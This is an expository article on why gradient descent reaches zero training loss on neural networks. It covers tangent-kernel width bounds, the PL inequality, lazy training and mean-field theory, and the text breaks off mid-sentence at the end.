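# Global convergence of gradient descent on neural networks: why proofs needed large width, and what replaces it when the input dimension is at least the sample size

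## Training as a non-convex problem, and what global convergence means

Global convergence means that a training algorithm reaches the lowest possible value of the loss, the number that measures how badly a network fits its training examples. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, changes the network's weights a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In practice it often brings the loss of a large network to zero. This is hard to explain because the classical guarantees for gradient descent cover convex problems, roughly those whose loss surface is a single bowl, and training a neural network is non-convex. Since the late 2010s mathematicians have proved convergence to zero loss in a number of special cases. Most of their theorems require far more neurons than training examples. A smaller group allows few neurons but requires each input to have at least as many coordinates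 as there are examples. "Global" describes the minimum that training reaches. Training may still fail from some starting points, and most of these theorems prescribe how the weights start.

### The network, the loss and the descent

A feedforward network turns an input x, a list of d numbers, into a prediction by passing it through L layers of weights. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix W and adds a vector b of constants, the biases. Every layer except the last then applies a fixed function σ, the activation, to each resulting number. With one output the whole computation is

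f(x, w) = W_L σ( … W_2 σ(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 … ) + b_L,

where w is the list of all weights and biases. Common activations are tanh and the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, each entry of a hidden layer is a neuron, and the input to σ at a neuron is its pre-activation. The depth is L. The width m is the number of neurons in the largest hidden layer.

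Let p be the length of w. A network with d = 3, L = 2 and m = 2 has 2 × (3 + 1) = 8 parameters in its first layer and 2 + 1 = 3 in its second, so p = 11. Width does not include the inputs, as in Chatterjee (2026), *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*. Under this convention, a network with ten neurons that each take a million input coordinates is narrow, even though it has more than ten million parameters.

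Suppose there are n training examples, inputs x_1, …, x_n with target values, or labels, y_1, …, y_n. The residual z_i = y_i − f(x_i, w) is the error on example i, and z is the vector of all n residuals. The training loss is the mean squared error,

S(w) = (1/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i, w))² = |z|²/n.

It is never negative, and it equals zero exactly when the network fits every example, which researchers call interpolation.

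Gradient descent starts from weights w_0 and repeats w_{k+1} = w_k − η ∇S(w_k), where ∇S is the gradient, the vector of partial derivatives of S with respect to each parameter, and η > 0 is the step size. As η shrinks to zero, the iterates approach a smooth curve, called gradient flow, that solves the differential equation dw/dt = −∇S(w). Proofs usually treat the flow first, because the loss never increases along it, and then check how large a step size the argument allows.

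### Why a zero gradient is not enough

A function is convex if its value at the midpoint of any two points is at most the average of its values at those points. For a smooth convex function, every stationary point (a point where the gradient is zero) is a global minimum, so gradient descent can stop only at a global minimum. The squared loss is convex in the network's outputs but generally not in its weights. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) builds its analysis on this contrast.

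The training loss can be non-convex even for a network with one neuron. With identity activation and no biases, the network computes a·u·x, where u is the first-layer weight and a is the output weight. On a single example with x = 1 and y = 1, the loss is S = (1 − au)². The weights (a, u) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit the example exactly, but their midpoint (0, 0) has loss 1, so S is not convex. The gradient at (0, 0) is also zero, because each weight's derivative contains the other weight as a factor.

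Whether gradient descent ends up there depends on where it starts. With step size 0.1 from (1, 0), the loss goes 1, 0.64, 0.39, 0.22 and continues towards zero. From (1, −1), it goes 4, 1.85, 1.42, 1.23 and levels off at 1, while both weights shrink towards the origin. The origin is a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Gradient descent started slightly off the line a = −u would eventually move away from it, but exact gradient descent started on the line stays on it.

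Larger networks with ReLU activations can also have spurious local minima, which are worse because no small change of the weights lowers the loss although a better solution exists elsewhere. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) gives a computer-assisted proof that such minima occur when one network of 6 to 20 neurons is trained to copy another of the same size. Gradient flow can reach them. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026), runs from 10,000 starts ended at a handful of distinct positive loss levels when the two networks had equal width, and mostly near zero when the copying network had two extra neurons. But extra width does not always help. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) constructs a target network with three neurons and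 two inputs for which spurious minima persist at every width m ≥ 3 of the copying network. These three works concern the population loss, the average error over the input distribution, so they do not contradict theorems about a finite training set. They do rule out any general claim that network losses have no bad minima.

Convergence to a stationary point therefore does not imply convergence to a global minimum. In *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, Mu and Klabjan (2026) proved convergence to a stationary point for any width, depth, data and start, given smooth activations and a step size that shrinks as the weights grow. Over T steps, the smallest squared gradient norm is at most a constant times 1/T^(1/L). The failing run from (1, −1) is consistent with such a theorem, because its gradient goes to zero with the loss stuck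 at 1.

### More parameters than examples

Fitting the data exactly means solving n equations, f(x_i, w) = y_i, in p unknowns. A network is overparameterised when p > n, in which case exact solutions typically exist. Liu, Zhu and Belkin point out in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* that these solutions typically form a curved surface of dimension p − n. A convex function cannot have a curved set of minimisers, so the loss is not convex even in a tiny neighbourhood of a perfect fit. The usual approach of getting close to a minimum and then relying on local convexity therefore fails.

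The one-neuron network has p = 2 parameters and n = 1 sample, and its solutions form the curve au = 1. The points (2, ½) and (½, 2) lie on this curve, but their midpoint (1.25, 1.25) has a loss of about 0.32. Gradient descent can fail on this network even though it is overparameterised, so having more parameters than samples does not guarantee global convergence.

### The tangent kernel

What a proof needs is a reason why the gradient cannot vanish while the loss is positive, and a short calculation finds the quantity to watch. Write g_i for the gradient of the output f(x_i, w) with respect to the weights. Differentiating the loss gives

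∇S = −(2/n) Σ z_i g_i.

The squared length of this vector is a double sum over pairs of examples:

|∇S|² = (4/n²) Σ_i Σ_j z_i z_j (g_i · g_j) = (4/n²) zᵀH z.

Here H(w) is the n × n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product g_i · g_j. This is the tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced under the name neural tangent kernel. Since S = |z|²/n, dividing gives

|∇S|²/S = (4/n) · zᵀH z/|z|² ≥ (4/n) λ_min(H).

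The last step uses the standard fact that λ_min(H), the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric matrix H, is the smallest value of zᵀH z/|z|² over all non-zero vectors z. If λ_min(H) is positive at some w, then w can be a stationary point only if S is zero there.

Along gradient flow the residuals obey dz/dt = −(2/n) H z, so the entry of H for examples i and j measures how much a weight change that corrects the error on example j also moves the output on example i. For example, if n = 2 and H has ones on the diagonal and 0.9 off it, the network treats the two examples almost alike, and the eigenvalues of H are 1.9 and 0.1. If both residuals equal 1, the loss is 1 and |∇S|² is 3.8. If the residuals are 1 and −1, the loss is again 1 but |∇S|² is only 0.2, because the corrections the two examples need nearly cancel. If H stayed fixed, reducing the loss a hundredfold would take about 1.2 units of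 time in the first case and 23 in the second. If the off-diagonal entries were 1 instead of 0.9, the second case would have no gradient at all, which is what happens when the same input appears twice with different labels.

H is the product of the n × p matrix with rows g_i and its transpose, so H has rank at most p. If there are fewer parameters than examples, λ_min(H) is therefore zero at every w. Liu and colleagues add a partial converse to the inequality. If λ_min(H) is zero at some point, then there are labels for which the gradient vanishes there with positive loss. A guarantee for arbitrary labels thus requires λ_min(H) to be positive wherever it uses the bound.

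### From a gradient bound to a rate

The bound on |∇S|²/S has the form of an old condition in optimisation. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, or PL inequality, requires a constant α > 0 with

|∇S(w)|² ≥ α S(w).

Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, trace it to two papers of 1963, one by Boris Polyak and one by Stanisław Łojasiewicz. (They write it with a factor ½ and for functions whose minimum need not be zero.) It says that the slope can be small only where the loss is small. Along gradient flow, the consequence takes three lines:

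1. By the chain rule, dS/dt = ∇S · dw/dt = −|∇S|² ≤ −αS.
2. Hence the derivative of e^(αt) S(w(t)) is at most zero.
3. Hence S(w(t)) ≤ e^(−αt) S(w(0)).

Optimisation researchers call such exponential decay a linear rate. For gradient descent, this means that each step multiplies the loss by at most a fixed factor below one. If the gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved, a step of size 1/β lowers the loss by at least |∇S|²/(2β), so by the PL inequality it multiplies the loss by at most 1 − α/(2β). For networks, no single β holds for all weights because, as Mu and Klabjan stress, the loss surface can become arbitrarily steep and curved as the weights grow. Proofs for gradient descent therefore confine the weights to a bounded region or shrink the steps.

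The argument does not use convexity. Karimi and colleagues give the example x² + 3 sin²x, which curves downwards near x = π/2 and still satisfies the inequality, with α = 1/16. Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani (2022), in *Conditions for linear convergence of the gradient method for non-convex optimization*, showed that for smooth problems and fixed step sizes, the inequality is both necessary and sufficient for gradient descent to converge linearly to the optimal value.

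The inequality usually cannot hold over a network's whole weight space, though, because it would make every stationary point a global minimum, and typical deep networks have stationary points that are not global minima. It needs to hold only where training goes, so the theorems use a local version on a ball around the starting weights. Given the kernel bound, proofs of a linear rate therefore share the task of showing that λ_min(H) stays above some positive number along the whole training path, so that α can be 4/n times that number.

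In the one-neuron network, gradient flow can succeed or fail depending on where it starts. Here H is the single number a² + u², which is zero only at the origin. Gradient flow keeps a² − u² constant. From (1, 0), this gives a² = 1 + u², so H stays at least 1 and the loss is at most e^(−4t). From (1, −1), a = −u throughout, and the weights and H both tend to zero. A positive λ_min(H) at the start therefore does not guarantee success, since it is 2 at the failing start and 1 at the successful one. One way to keep λ_min(H) away from zero is to make the network so wide that its weights barely move, a regime called lazy training.

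### Three different claims

Discussions of why networks train well often conflate three claims: that weights with zero loss exist, that gradient descent finds them, and that the trained network predicts well on new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) separates these issues as representation, optimisation and generalisation.

It is easy to show that some weights fit the training data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, constructed a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters that can fit any labels on any n distinct inputs in d dimensions. Their construction chooses the weights directly, so it doesn't show whether gradient descent would find them.

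A network can have weights that solve a problem even when gradient descent cannot find them efficiently. Parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd or even, are an example. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that networks of modest size can express every parity function exactly, yet gradient descent cannot learn the whole family in a polynomial number of steps under the standard model, which treats it as a method that uses averaged gradients. This hardness concerns error over all possible inputs. The convergence theorems address only fitting a finite list of examples, which may still be easy for parity functions.

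Zhang and colleagues found that large networks fit even random labels. One image classifier reached 100% training accuracy on the ten-class CIFAR-10 data set with both the true labels and random ones. Its accuracy on new images was about 86% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, no better than guessing, after training on the random ones. Convergence theorems that allow arbitrary labels apply to both cases, so zero training loss alone cannot imply good predictions.

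## Why the first proofs needed very wide networks

Given the kernel bound, a proof only has to keep λ_min(H) above a positive constant throughout training. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Póczos and colleagues, 2018) does this for two-layer ReLU networks by making them so wide that no neuron has to move far. Yuanzhi Li and Yingyu Liang had already noticed in 2018 that training a wide network changes few of its neurons' on/off states. But the width in their theorem grows as the target loss shrinks, so the theorem doesn't guarantee zero loss at any finite width.

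### The kernel at a random start

The network is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r σ(w_r · x),

where σ is the ReLU, w_r is the weight vector of neuron r, and there are no biases. At the start, the entries of every w_r are independent standard normal numbers, and each output weight a_r is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Training changes only the vectors w_r. The inputs have length 1, the labels are bounded, and no two inputs are parallel.

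A neuron is active on x_i if w_r · x_i ≥ 0. The gradient of f(x_i) with respect to w_r is a_r x_i/√m if the neuron is active on x_i and zero otherwise. Since a_r² = 1, the tangent kernel is

H_ij = (x_i · x_j) × (share of the m neurons that are active on both x_i and x_j).

H depends on the weights only through which neurons are active on each input. As m grows, the share of neurons active on both of two inputs at a random start approaches the probability (π − θ)/(2π), where θ is the angle between the inputs. Du and colleagues call the limiting matrix H^∞ and its smallest eigenvalue λ_0.

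Nearly identical inputs make λ_0 small. With two examples, H^∞ has ½ on the diagonal. If the inputs are at right angles, the off-diagonal entry is 0 and λ_0 = ½. At 60 degrees the entry is 1/6 and λ_0 = 1/3. At 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, the entry is 0.482 and λ_0 is 0.018.

For any number of examples, λ_0 is positive as long as no two inputs are parallel. Du and colleagues prove this by assigning to example i a function of the weight vector w that equals x_i where w · x_i ≥ 0 and zero elsewhere. H^∞ is the matrix of inner products between these n functions, so λ_0 is positive exactly when the functions are linearly independent. The function for example i jumps across the plane w · x_i = 0. Inputs that are not parallel have different planes, so the other functions cannot cancel this jump, and function i must have coefficient zero in any linear combination that equals zero. The argument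 does not need d ≥ n. For example, three inputs in a plane are linearly dependent, but their three functions are independent if no two of the inputs are parallel.

At finite width m, H only approximates H^∞. Each entry of H is an average of m independent terms of size at most 1, so Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the entries are within a constant multiple of √(log(n/δ)/m) of their limits. If every entry of this n × n matrix is within ε of its limit, its eigenvalues are within nε of theirs. A width of order (n²/λ_0²) log(n/δ) therefore keeps the eigenvalues within λ_0/4 of their limits, so training starts with λ_min(H) ≥ ¾λ_0.

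### How far the neurons may move

During training, H changes only when a neuron switches on or off for some example. Neuron r can switch on example i only if its weight vector moves by at least |w_r(0) · x_i|, the size of its starting pre-activation. This pre-activation is standard normal, so it lies within R of zero with probability at most 2R/√(2π), about 0.8R. So if no neuron's weight vector moves further than a small R, few neurons can switch on a given example.

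An entry H_ij involves two examples, so its expected change is at most about 1.6R. Over all n² entries the expected total is at most 1.6n²R. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the total is below 1.6n²R/δ. The total also bounds how far the eigenvalues can shift. Setting it equal to λ_0/4 gives the permitted radius

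R = c δ λ_0/n², with c about 0.16.

For weights within this radius of their initial values, λ_min(H) is at least λ_0/2. The bound holds for all such weights at once because the count includes every neuron that could switch within the radius.

### Why no neuron leaves this radius

Du and colleagues use half the sum of the squared errors as the loss, which is n/2 times S. Gradient flow on their loss follows the same path as gradient flow on S, only n/2 times faster, so distances and widths are the same. On their clock the residuals obey dz/dt = −Hz. As long as λ_min(H) ≥ λ_0/2, this gives

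|z(t)| ≤ e^(−λ_0 t/2) |z(0)|.

The speed of neuron r is the length of a sum of n vectors, each at most |z_i|/√m long. Even if all of them point the same way, the speed is at most Σ|z_i|/√m, and hence at most √(n/m) |z|. Integrating over all time bounds the distance the neuron can travel:

distance ≤ 2√n |z(0)|/(√m λ_0).

(The paper's main text omits the factor 2 that comes from the exponent λ_0/2, which doesn't change the order of magnitude.) At initialization, the random signs a_r keep each output of order one, so |z(0)|² has a mean of order n. By Markov's inequality, it is at most of order n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ, so the distance is at most of order n/(√(mδ) λ_0).

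The reasoning looks circular, because the distance bound assumes a good kernel and the kernel bound assumes a short distance. To break the circle, suppose that some neuron does reach distance R, and take the first moment at which this happens. Until then every neuron was within R, so the kernel was good and the distance bound applied. If that bound is smaller than R, the neuron cannot have got there. All that remains is to make m large enough that

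n/(√(mδ) λ_0) is below a small multiple of δλ_0/n².

Solving for m gives a width of order n⁶/(λ_0⁴ δ³), which agrees with the theorem in the paper. The distance contributes a factor of n, with √n from summing over n examples and √n from the size of the starting residual. Summing the n² entries of H contributes another factor of n². Because the distance falls only as 1/√m, solving for m squares the requirement, which turns n³ into n⁶ and λ_0² into λ_0⁴. In the δ³ term, δ² comes from the radius and the remaining δ from the starting loss.

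For gradient flow on S, the result is S(w(t)) ≤ e^(−2λ_0 t/n) S(w(0)), which is the rate the PL inequality gives with constant (4/n)(λ_0/2).

The theorem also holds if training changes the output weights, or if gradient descent replaces gradient flow. Training the output weights adds a second matrix to the kernel. That matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it cannot lower λ_min, and the required width grows only by a logarithmic factor. Under gradient descent, neurons can switch between active and inactive within a step, so for each example Du and colleagues separate out the neurons that could switch and treat their effect as an error. The required width is of the same order, and the step size for their loss is of order λ_0/n². Reducing the loss to a fraction ε of its starting value then takes on the order of (n²/λ_0²) log(1/ε) steps.

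### The bound for 1,000 examples

For n = 1,000, the factor n⁶ is 10¹⁸. The eigenvalues of H^∞ average ½, so λ_0 is at most ½ and the factor 1/λ_0⁴ is at least 16. If the inputs are 1,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, λ_0 is about ¼ and n⁶/λ_0⁴ is about 2.6 × 10²⁰. A network of that width would have on the order of 10²³ weights. Allowing a failure probability of 0.1 multiplies the width by 1,000, and the constants omitted from the order notation multiply it by hundreds more. Zhang and colleagues' direct construction, however, fits any labels on such data with 3,000 parameters.

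The required width is so large because the proof lets each neuron move only a distance R from its starting point. In this example R is about 4 × 10⁻⁹ and a starting weight vector has length about 32, so each neuron can move by roughly one part in eight billion of its length. Making the kernel close to its infinite-width limit at the start takes far less width, since (n²/λ_0²) log(n/δ) is only about 1.5 × 10⁸.

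Closely spaced inputs increase the required width. In *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, Zou and Gu (2019) showed that λ_0 is at least a constant times φ/n², where φ is the smallest distance between two inputs, assuming all inputs have length 1 and the same positive last coordinate. If λ_0 is as small as this bound allows, the requirement n⁶/λ_0⁴ becomes n¹⁴/φ⁴.

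Du and colleagues trained networks of several widths on data like those in the example, 1,000 random points on the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions with random labels. Wider networks converged faster, switched a smaller share of their neurons and moved less. These results support the mechanism but not the exponent, since no computer could hold a network as wide as the theorem requires. The proof takes the worst case at each stage. It treats all examples as pushing a neuron in the same direction, and it bounds the change in the eigenvalues by the sum of all changes in H. Du and colleagues chose the simplest probability bounds and expected sharper ones to reduce the width. Later proofs have lowered it considerably. The data in the experiments are also a favourable case, because 1,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions are linearly independent with probability one.

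### From two layers to many

A second paper by Du, Lee and colleagues, *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), extended the argument to any number of layers for smooth activations such as softplus, log(1 + e^z). For two layers, smoothness lowers the required width's dependence on n from n⁶ to n⁴. If every neuron moves by at most R, each entry of H changes by at most a constant times R, with certainty. The eigenvalues of H therefore shift by at most a multiple of nR, so the permitted radius is of order λ_0/n instead of λ_0/n². The distance n/(√m λ_0) is within this radius once m is of order n⁴/λ_0⁴.

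Depth increases the width the proof requires. A small error in the first layer's kernel carries into the next, and in this analysis every layer may multiply the error by a constant. To compensate, the width must be 2^O(L) n⁴/λ⁴ for L layers, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a limiting kernel for the last hidden layer. Residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, can avoid this exponential growth. If the added output is scaled by a factor of order 1/L, each layer multiplies the error by only 1 + O(1/L), so the total growth over L layers is bounded by a constant. The required width is then of order n⁴L², ignoring quantities that depend only on the data.

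At the same time, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) proved in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* that, for deep ReLU networks, the squared gradient norm is at least a positive multiple of the loss in a small ball around a random start. This is a local PL inequality, so the ball contains no stationary point with positive loss. Because the ReLU has a corner at zero, the loss is not smooth, and the usual estimate of how much a step lowers it does not apply. They used a weaker estimate whose extra term matters less as the width grows, and showed that training converges before it leaves the ball. The width they require is polynomial in n, L and 1/φ. The theorem also covers several other losses and stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random subset of the examples at each step.

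The polynomial is very large. Zou and Gu put it at n²⁴L¹²/φ⁸ for a network with one output, which is at least 10⁷² when n = 1,000. In their second paper, Du and colleagues quote n³⁰L³⁰, presumably from the first version of Allen-Zhu and colleagues' proof, since the figure includes a factor log²(1/ε) that Allen-Zhu and colleagues later removed. Allen-Zhu and colleagues did not try to reduce the exponents, and they attribute the large values mostly to a worst-case treatment of the corner in the ReLU.

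The two groups disagreed about how depth affects the required width. Du and colleagues took their polynomial width for residual networks as evidence that these are easier to train than plain ones. Allen-Zhu and colleagues objected that plain ReLU networks also need only polynomial width, and that the eigenvalue λ in Du and colleagues' bound depends on depth in a way their proof does not quantify. At least for ReLU networks, the exponential factor is an artefact of the proof method. Du and colleagues note in a footnote that special activations and carefully chosen starting weights may avoid it.

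In *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, Zou, Cao and colleagues (2018) proved a similar result for binary classification with a broad family of losses. Their proof also relies on the weights staying close to their random Gaussian initialization.

### The infinite-width limit

The matrix H^∞ is a special case of a limit that Jacot and colleagues had found for networks of any depth. They draw all starting weights from a standard normal distribution and divide each layer's sum by the square root of the number of terms. As the hidden widths go to infinity, the tangent kernel at the random start converges to a matrix that depends on the inputs, the depth, the activation and the variance of the starting weights, but not on the random draw. If the activation has a bounded second derivative, the kernel in this limit also stays constant over any fixed stretch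 of training time. For inputs on the unit sphere and any non-polynomial activation, they proved that the limiting kernel is positive definite when L ≥ 2.

When H is constant, the equation dz/dt = −(2/n)Hz has an explicit solution, in which the component of the residual along each eigenvector of H decays exponentially at a rate of 2/n times the corresponding eigenvalue. Jacot and colleagues give these unequal rates as a reason to stop training early, before the network fits the slow components.

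Their theorem fixes the training time and then lets the width grow, so by itself it does not show that a network of any particular finite width reaches zero loss. Du's and Allen-Zhu's groups proved convergence to zero loss at a finite width by controlling the kernel for all time.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, described what happens to the network itself. They compared it with its linearisation, the model

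f_lin(x, w) = f(x, w_0) + g(x) · (w − w_0),

where g(x) is the gradient of the output at the starting weights. This model is linear in w, so its squared loss is convex and its training has an exact formula. Suppose that all hidden layers have width m, the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel is positive, and the step size is below a threshold that the kernel's largest and smallest eigenvalues determine. Then, with probability close to one, the outputs of the network and of its linearisation differ by at most order 1/√m on any given input of length at most 1, throughout training. The kernel also changes by at most order 1/√m.

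A wide two-layer network can fit the data even though its weights hardly move. Each of the m neurons enters the output with weight 1/√m and moves a distance of order 1/√m, so it changes the output by order 1/m. Training pushes these changes in a common direction, and they add up to order one. The whole weight vector moves by at most order n/λ_0 regardless of width, while its initial length grows like √(md).

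In experiments, Lee and colleagues found that networks of practical size closely followed their linearisations. These included a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, trained on 256 images, and a residual network with 1,024 channels, trained on the full CIFAR-10 set. The gap between a network and its linearisation shrank with width and grew with the number of training examples. They concluded that a surprising number of realistic networks may behave this way.

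### Lazy training and the objection about features

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named this behaviour in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* and disputed its usual explanation. They call training lazy if the model stays close to its linearisation until training stops. They attribute this to the scale of the model's output, and argue that width matters only because of the scaling that usually comes with it.

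The one-neuron network is enough to show this. Multiply its output by a constant s, so that it computes s·a·u on the single example x = 1, y = 1, and start from (a, u) = (1, 0). Gradient flow still keeps a² − u² = 1, and it stops when s·a·u = 1. This determines the end point exactly:

| Output scale s | End point (a, u) | Distance moved | Increase in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.272, 0.786) | 0.83 | 124% |
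| 10 | (1.005, 0.100) | 0.10 | 2% |
| 100 | (1.00005, 0.010) | 0.01 | 0.02% |

All three runs are consistent with the example. At s = 100 the weights barely move and H stays nearly constant, even though the network has only one neuron.

Chizat and colleagues proved a general version for any smooth model whose initial output is zero. If the initial tangent kernel is positive definite and the output scale is large enough, gradient flow drives the squared loss to zero at a linear rate. For a two-layer network with output scale s(m) in front of a sum over m neurons, they showed that training becomes lazy whenever m·s(m) goes to infinity with m, provided the neurons' initial contributions average to zero. The proof by Du and colleagues uses s(m) = 1/√m, so m·s(m) = √m, which goes to infinity.

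They object that such a network does not learn features, as practitioners usually believe deep networks do. Learning features means that training adapts the quantities the hidden neurons compute to the task. In a lazy network, the random starting weights determine these quantities, and training only chooses how to combine them. Such a network amounts to a kernel method, an older technique that fits a linear model on fixed features.

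To test whether this matters, Chizat and colleagues first trained two-layer networks to copy a target network with three neurons. Starting from small weights, the neurons turned towards the target's three directions. Starting from large weights, they hardly moved, and the network still fitted the training data but predicted worse on new inputs. The group then trained two widened image classifiers on CIFAR-10, each once in the standard way and once with a huge output scale that made it lazy:

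| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Earlier linear methods on fixed features had reached 82% to 84% test accuracy, well above the lazy networks. The lazy networks also failed to fit the training data. They had more than enough parameters to do so, but the smallest eigenvalues (λ_min) of their kernels were so small that training stalled long before they fit it. A linear convergence rate is therefore a weak guarantee when λ_min is tiny.

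These results are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues, who showed that a wide enough network trained with small enough steps follows its linearisation. Chizat and colleagues argue that the best-performing networks are far from this regime, and their comparison supports that for two common image classifiers. The convergence theorems still hold for training loss, but they explain the success of training only for networks that behave like linear models. Some of the results for d ≥ n avoid this limitation.

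### Neurons as a probability distribution

A different scaling lets neurons move freely even at infinite width. If the output is an average,

f(x) = (1/m) Σ_r a_r σ(w_r · x),

then a neuron contributes only 1/m, and to change the output by order one the neurons must typically move by order one. The order in which the neurons appear does not matter, so the network is equivalent to the distribution of its neurons over the space of pairs (a, w). With infinitely many neurons this can be any probability distribution μ with finite second moment, and gradient flow becomes a partial differential equation for how μ moves. Researchers call this the mean-field limit.

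The output is linear in μ, because mixing two populations of neurons mixes their outputs. The squared loss is therefore convex in μ, even though it is not convex in the individual weights. Convexity alone does not guarantee that gradient flow reaches a global minimum, because the flow cannot mix distributions freely. It can only move each neuron along a continuous path, and neurons may get stuck.

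In 2018 Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach proved that under suitable conditions this does not happen. As Chizat and colleagues restate the result, gradient flow on a two-layer network converges to a global optimum in the limit of infinitely many neurons if the starting weights are diverse enough. The theorem does not require lazy training, so it also covers runs in which the neurons move a long way.

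Extending the one-neuron example to many neurons shows how diversity among them helps. Suppose the neurons (a, u) have identity activation and their outputs are averaged, again with x = 1 and y = 1. With the residual z = 1 − (average of a·u) and time rescaled by m, each neuron obeys da/dt = 2zu and du/dt = 2za, so a + u grows at the rate 2z and a − u at the rate −2z. If all neurons start at (1, −1), a + u stays zero, so they shrink together to the origin and the loss ends at 1, even at infinite width. Now suppose that a positive share of neurons starts with a + u ≠ 0 and that some start with a ≠ u. If the distribution settled down with z > 0, a + u would grow exponentially without limit for the neurons where it started nonzero, which is a contradiction. If it settled with z < 0, the same contradiction would arise from a − u. The distribution can therefore settle only at z = 0, where the loss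 is zero.

The argument is similar for a non-linear activation. For a distribution μ, let g(w) = −(2/n) Σ z_i σ(w · x_i), the rate at which the loss changes as one adds neurons with weights w and output weight 1. If g is zero for every w, μ is a global minimiser by convexity. If g(w) is negative somewhere, a should grow for nearby neurons with positive a, since da/dt = −g(w). But w also moves, and might reach a point where g is positive. The hard part of the proof is therefore to find an escape region, a set of neurons whose output weights keep growing even as w moves. If the starting distribution has neurons everywhere, some lie in this region, and the distribution cannot converge to a non-optimal μ.

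In *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (May 2026), Petit, Poon and Peyré constructed escape regions for many more models. Earlier results covered activations such as the ReLU, for which doubling a positive or negative input doubles the output, and bounded activations such as the sigmoid in networks with a single output. The new theorems also cover smooth activations similar to the ReLU, such as GELU and SiLU, networks with several outputs, and a single layer of many-headed attention, the component that transformers use to relate the parts of their input. Some cases need an additional non-degeneracy condition. Petit, Poon and Peyré also showed that the limiting flow exists and is unique for Gaussian starting weights, whereas Chizat and Bach had required some of the weights to start within a bounded region.

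All of these global convergence results are conditional. Petit and colleagues prove that if the distribution of neurons converges in the Wasserstein-2 distance, its limit is a global minimiser. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance that neurons must travel to turn one distribution into the other. The theorem assumes that the flow converges, but the flow could in principle drift for ever, with some neurons running off to infinity. The theorem also gives no rate and no finite width. Du and colleagues note in their deep-network paper that mean-field results may require a number of neurons exponential in the size of the problem. Mean-field theory therefore describes neurons that really learn, unlike the kernel proofs, but it lacks their explicit width and guaranteed speed.

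A mean-field result by Chen and co-workers, which Petit and colleagues cite, gives a linear convergence rate for the loss on a finite training set. It applies to wide two-layer networks with fixed output weights and requires linearly independent inputs.

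## How far the width requirement has been lowered

Mean-field theory gives no finite width, so explicit bounds have come from refining the kernel proofs. By 2021 several groups had reduced the requirement from order n⁶ to about n neurons in one layer, and in 2022 another group reduced it to about n parameters in total. Some of the reduction comes from more careful estimates and some from basing the proof on different weights. The smallest bounds hold only for specially chosen starting weights or for networks in which training changes a single layer.

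### Tighter estimates for two-layer networks

Song and Yang (2019), in *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, kept the ReLU network and overall argument of Du and colleagues but tightened the probability estimates. Du and colleagues used Markov's inequality, which makes no use of the neurons' independence at initialization. Song and Yang used that independence to show that if every neuron moves by at most R, then with high probability no entry of H changes by more than a constant times R. Du and colleagues had bounded the shift in the eigenvalues by the plain sum of these changes, but Song and Yang used the square root of the sum of their squares, which is of order nR. Together, these improvements raise the permitted radius from order δλ_0/n² to order λ_0/n and lower the width to order n⁴/λ_0⁴, up to logarithms of n/δ. In the example with 1,000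 inputs, that is about 10¹⁴ neurons, ignoring constants.

They also reached n² under two extra conditions on the data. The first is that the kernel of a single random neuron differs from the average kernel by at most α, and the second is that all inner products between inputs are at most θ/√n. The required width is then of order n²α(α + θ²)/λ_0⁴. Both α and θ are small for nearly orthogonal inputs, but α can be as large as n and θ as large as √n. Das and Golikov (2019) point out in *Quadratic Number of Nodes Is Sufficient to Learn a Dataset* that the bound is then no better than n⁴.

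Smooth activations allow a larger reduction in width. In *Towards moderate overparameterization*, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019) trained only the first layer, as Du and colleagues did in their main theorem, but they worked with the Jacobian J, the n × p matrix whose rows are the output gradients g_i. Since H = JJᵀ, the smallest singular value of J is the square root of λ_min(H). They used a general theorem from their earlier paper, *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018). If J changes smoothly and its smallest singular value is at least s throughout a ball of radius 4|z(0)|/s around the start, then gradient descent with a small enough step converges at a linear rate and never leaves the ball. Every exact fit inside the ball is at least |z(0)|/S from the start, where S is the largest singular value of J, so the ball cannot be made much smaller in general.

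For a two-layer network with inputs of length 1 and labels of order one, the width follows in four steps:

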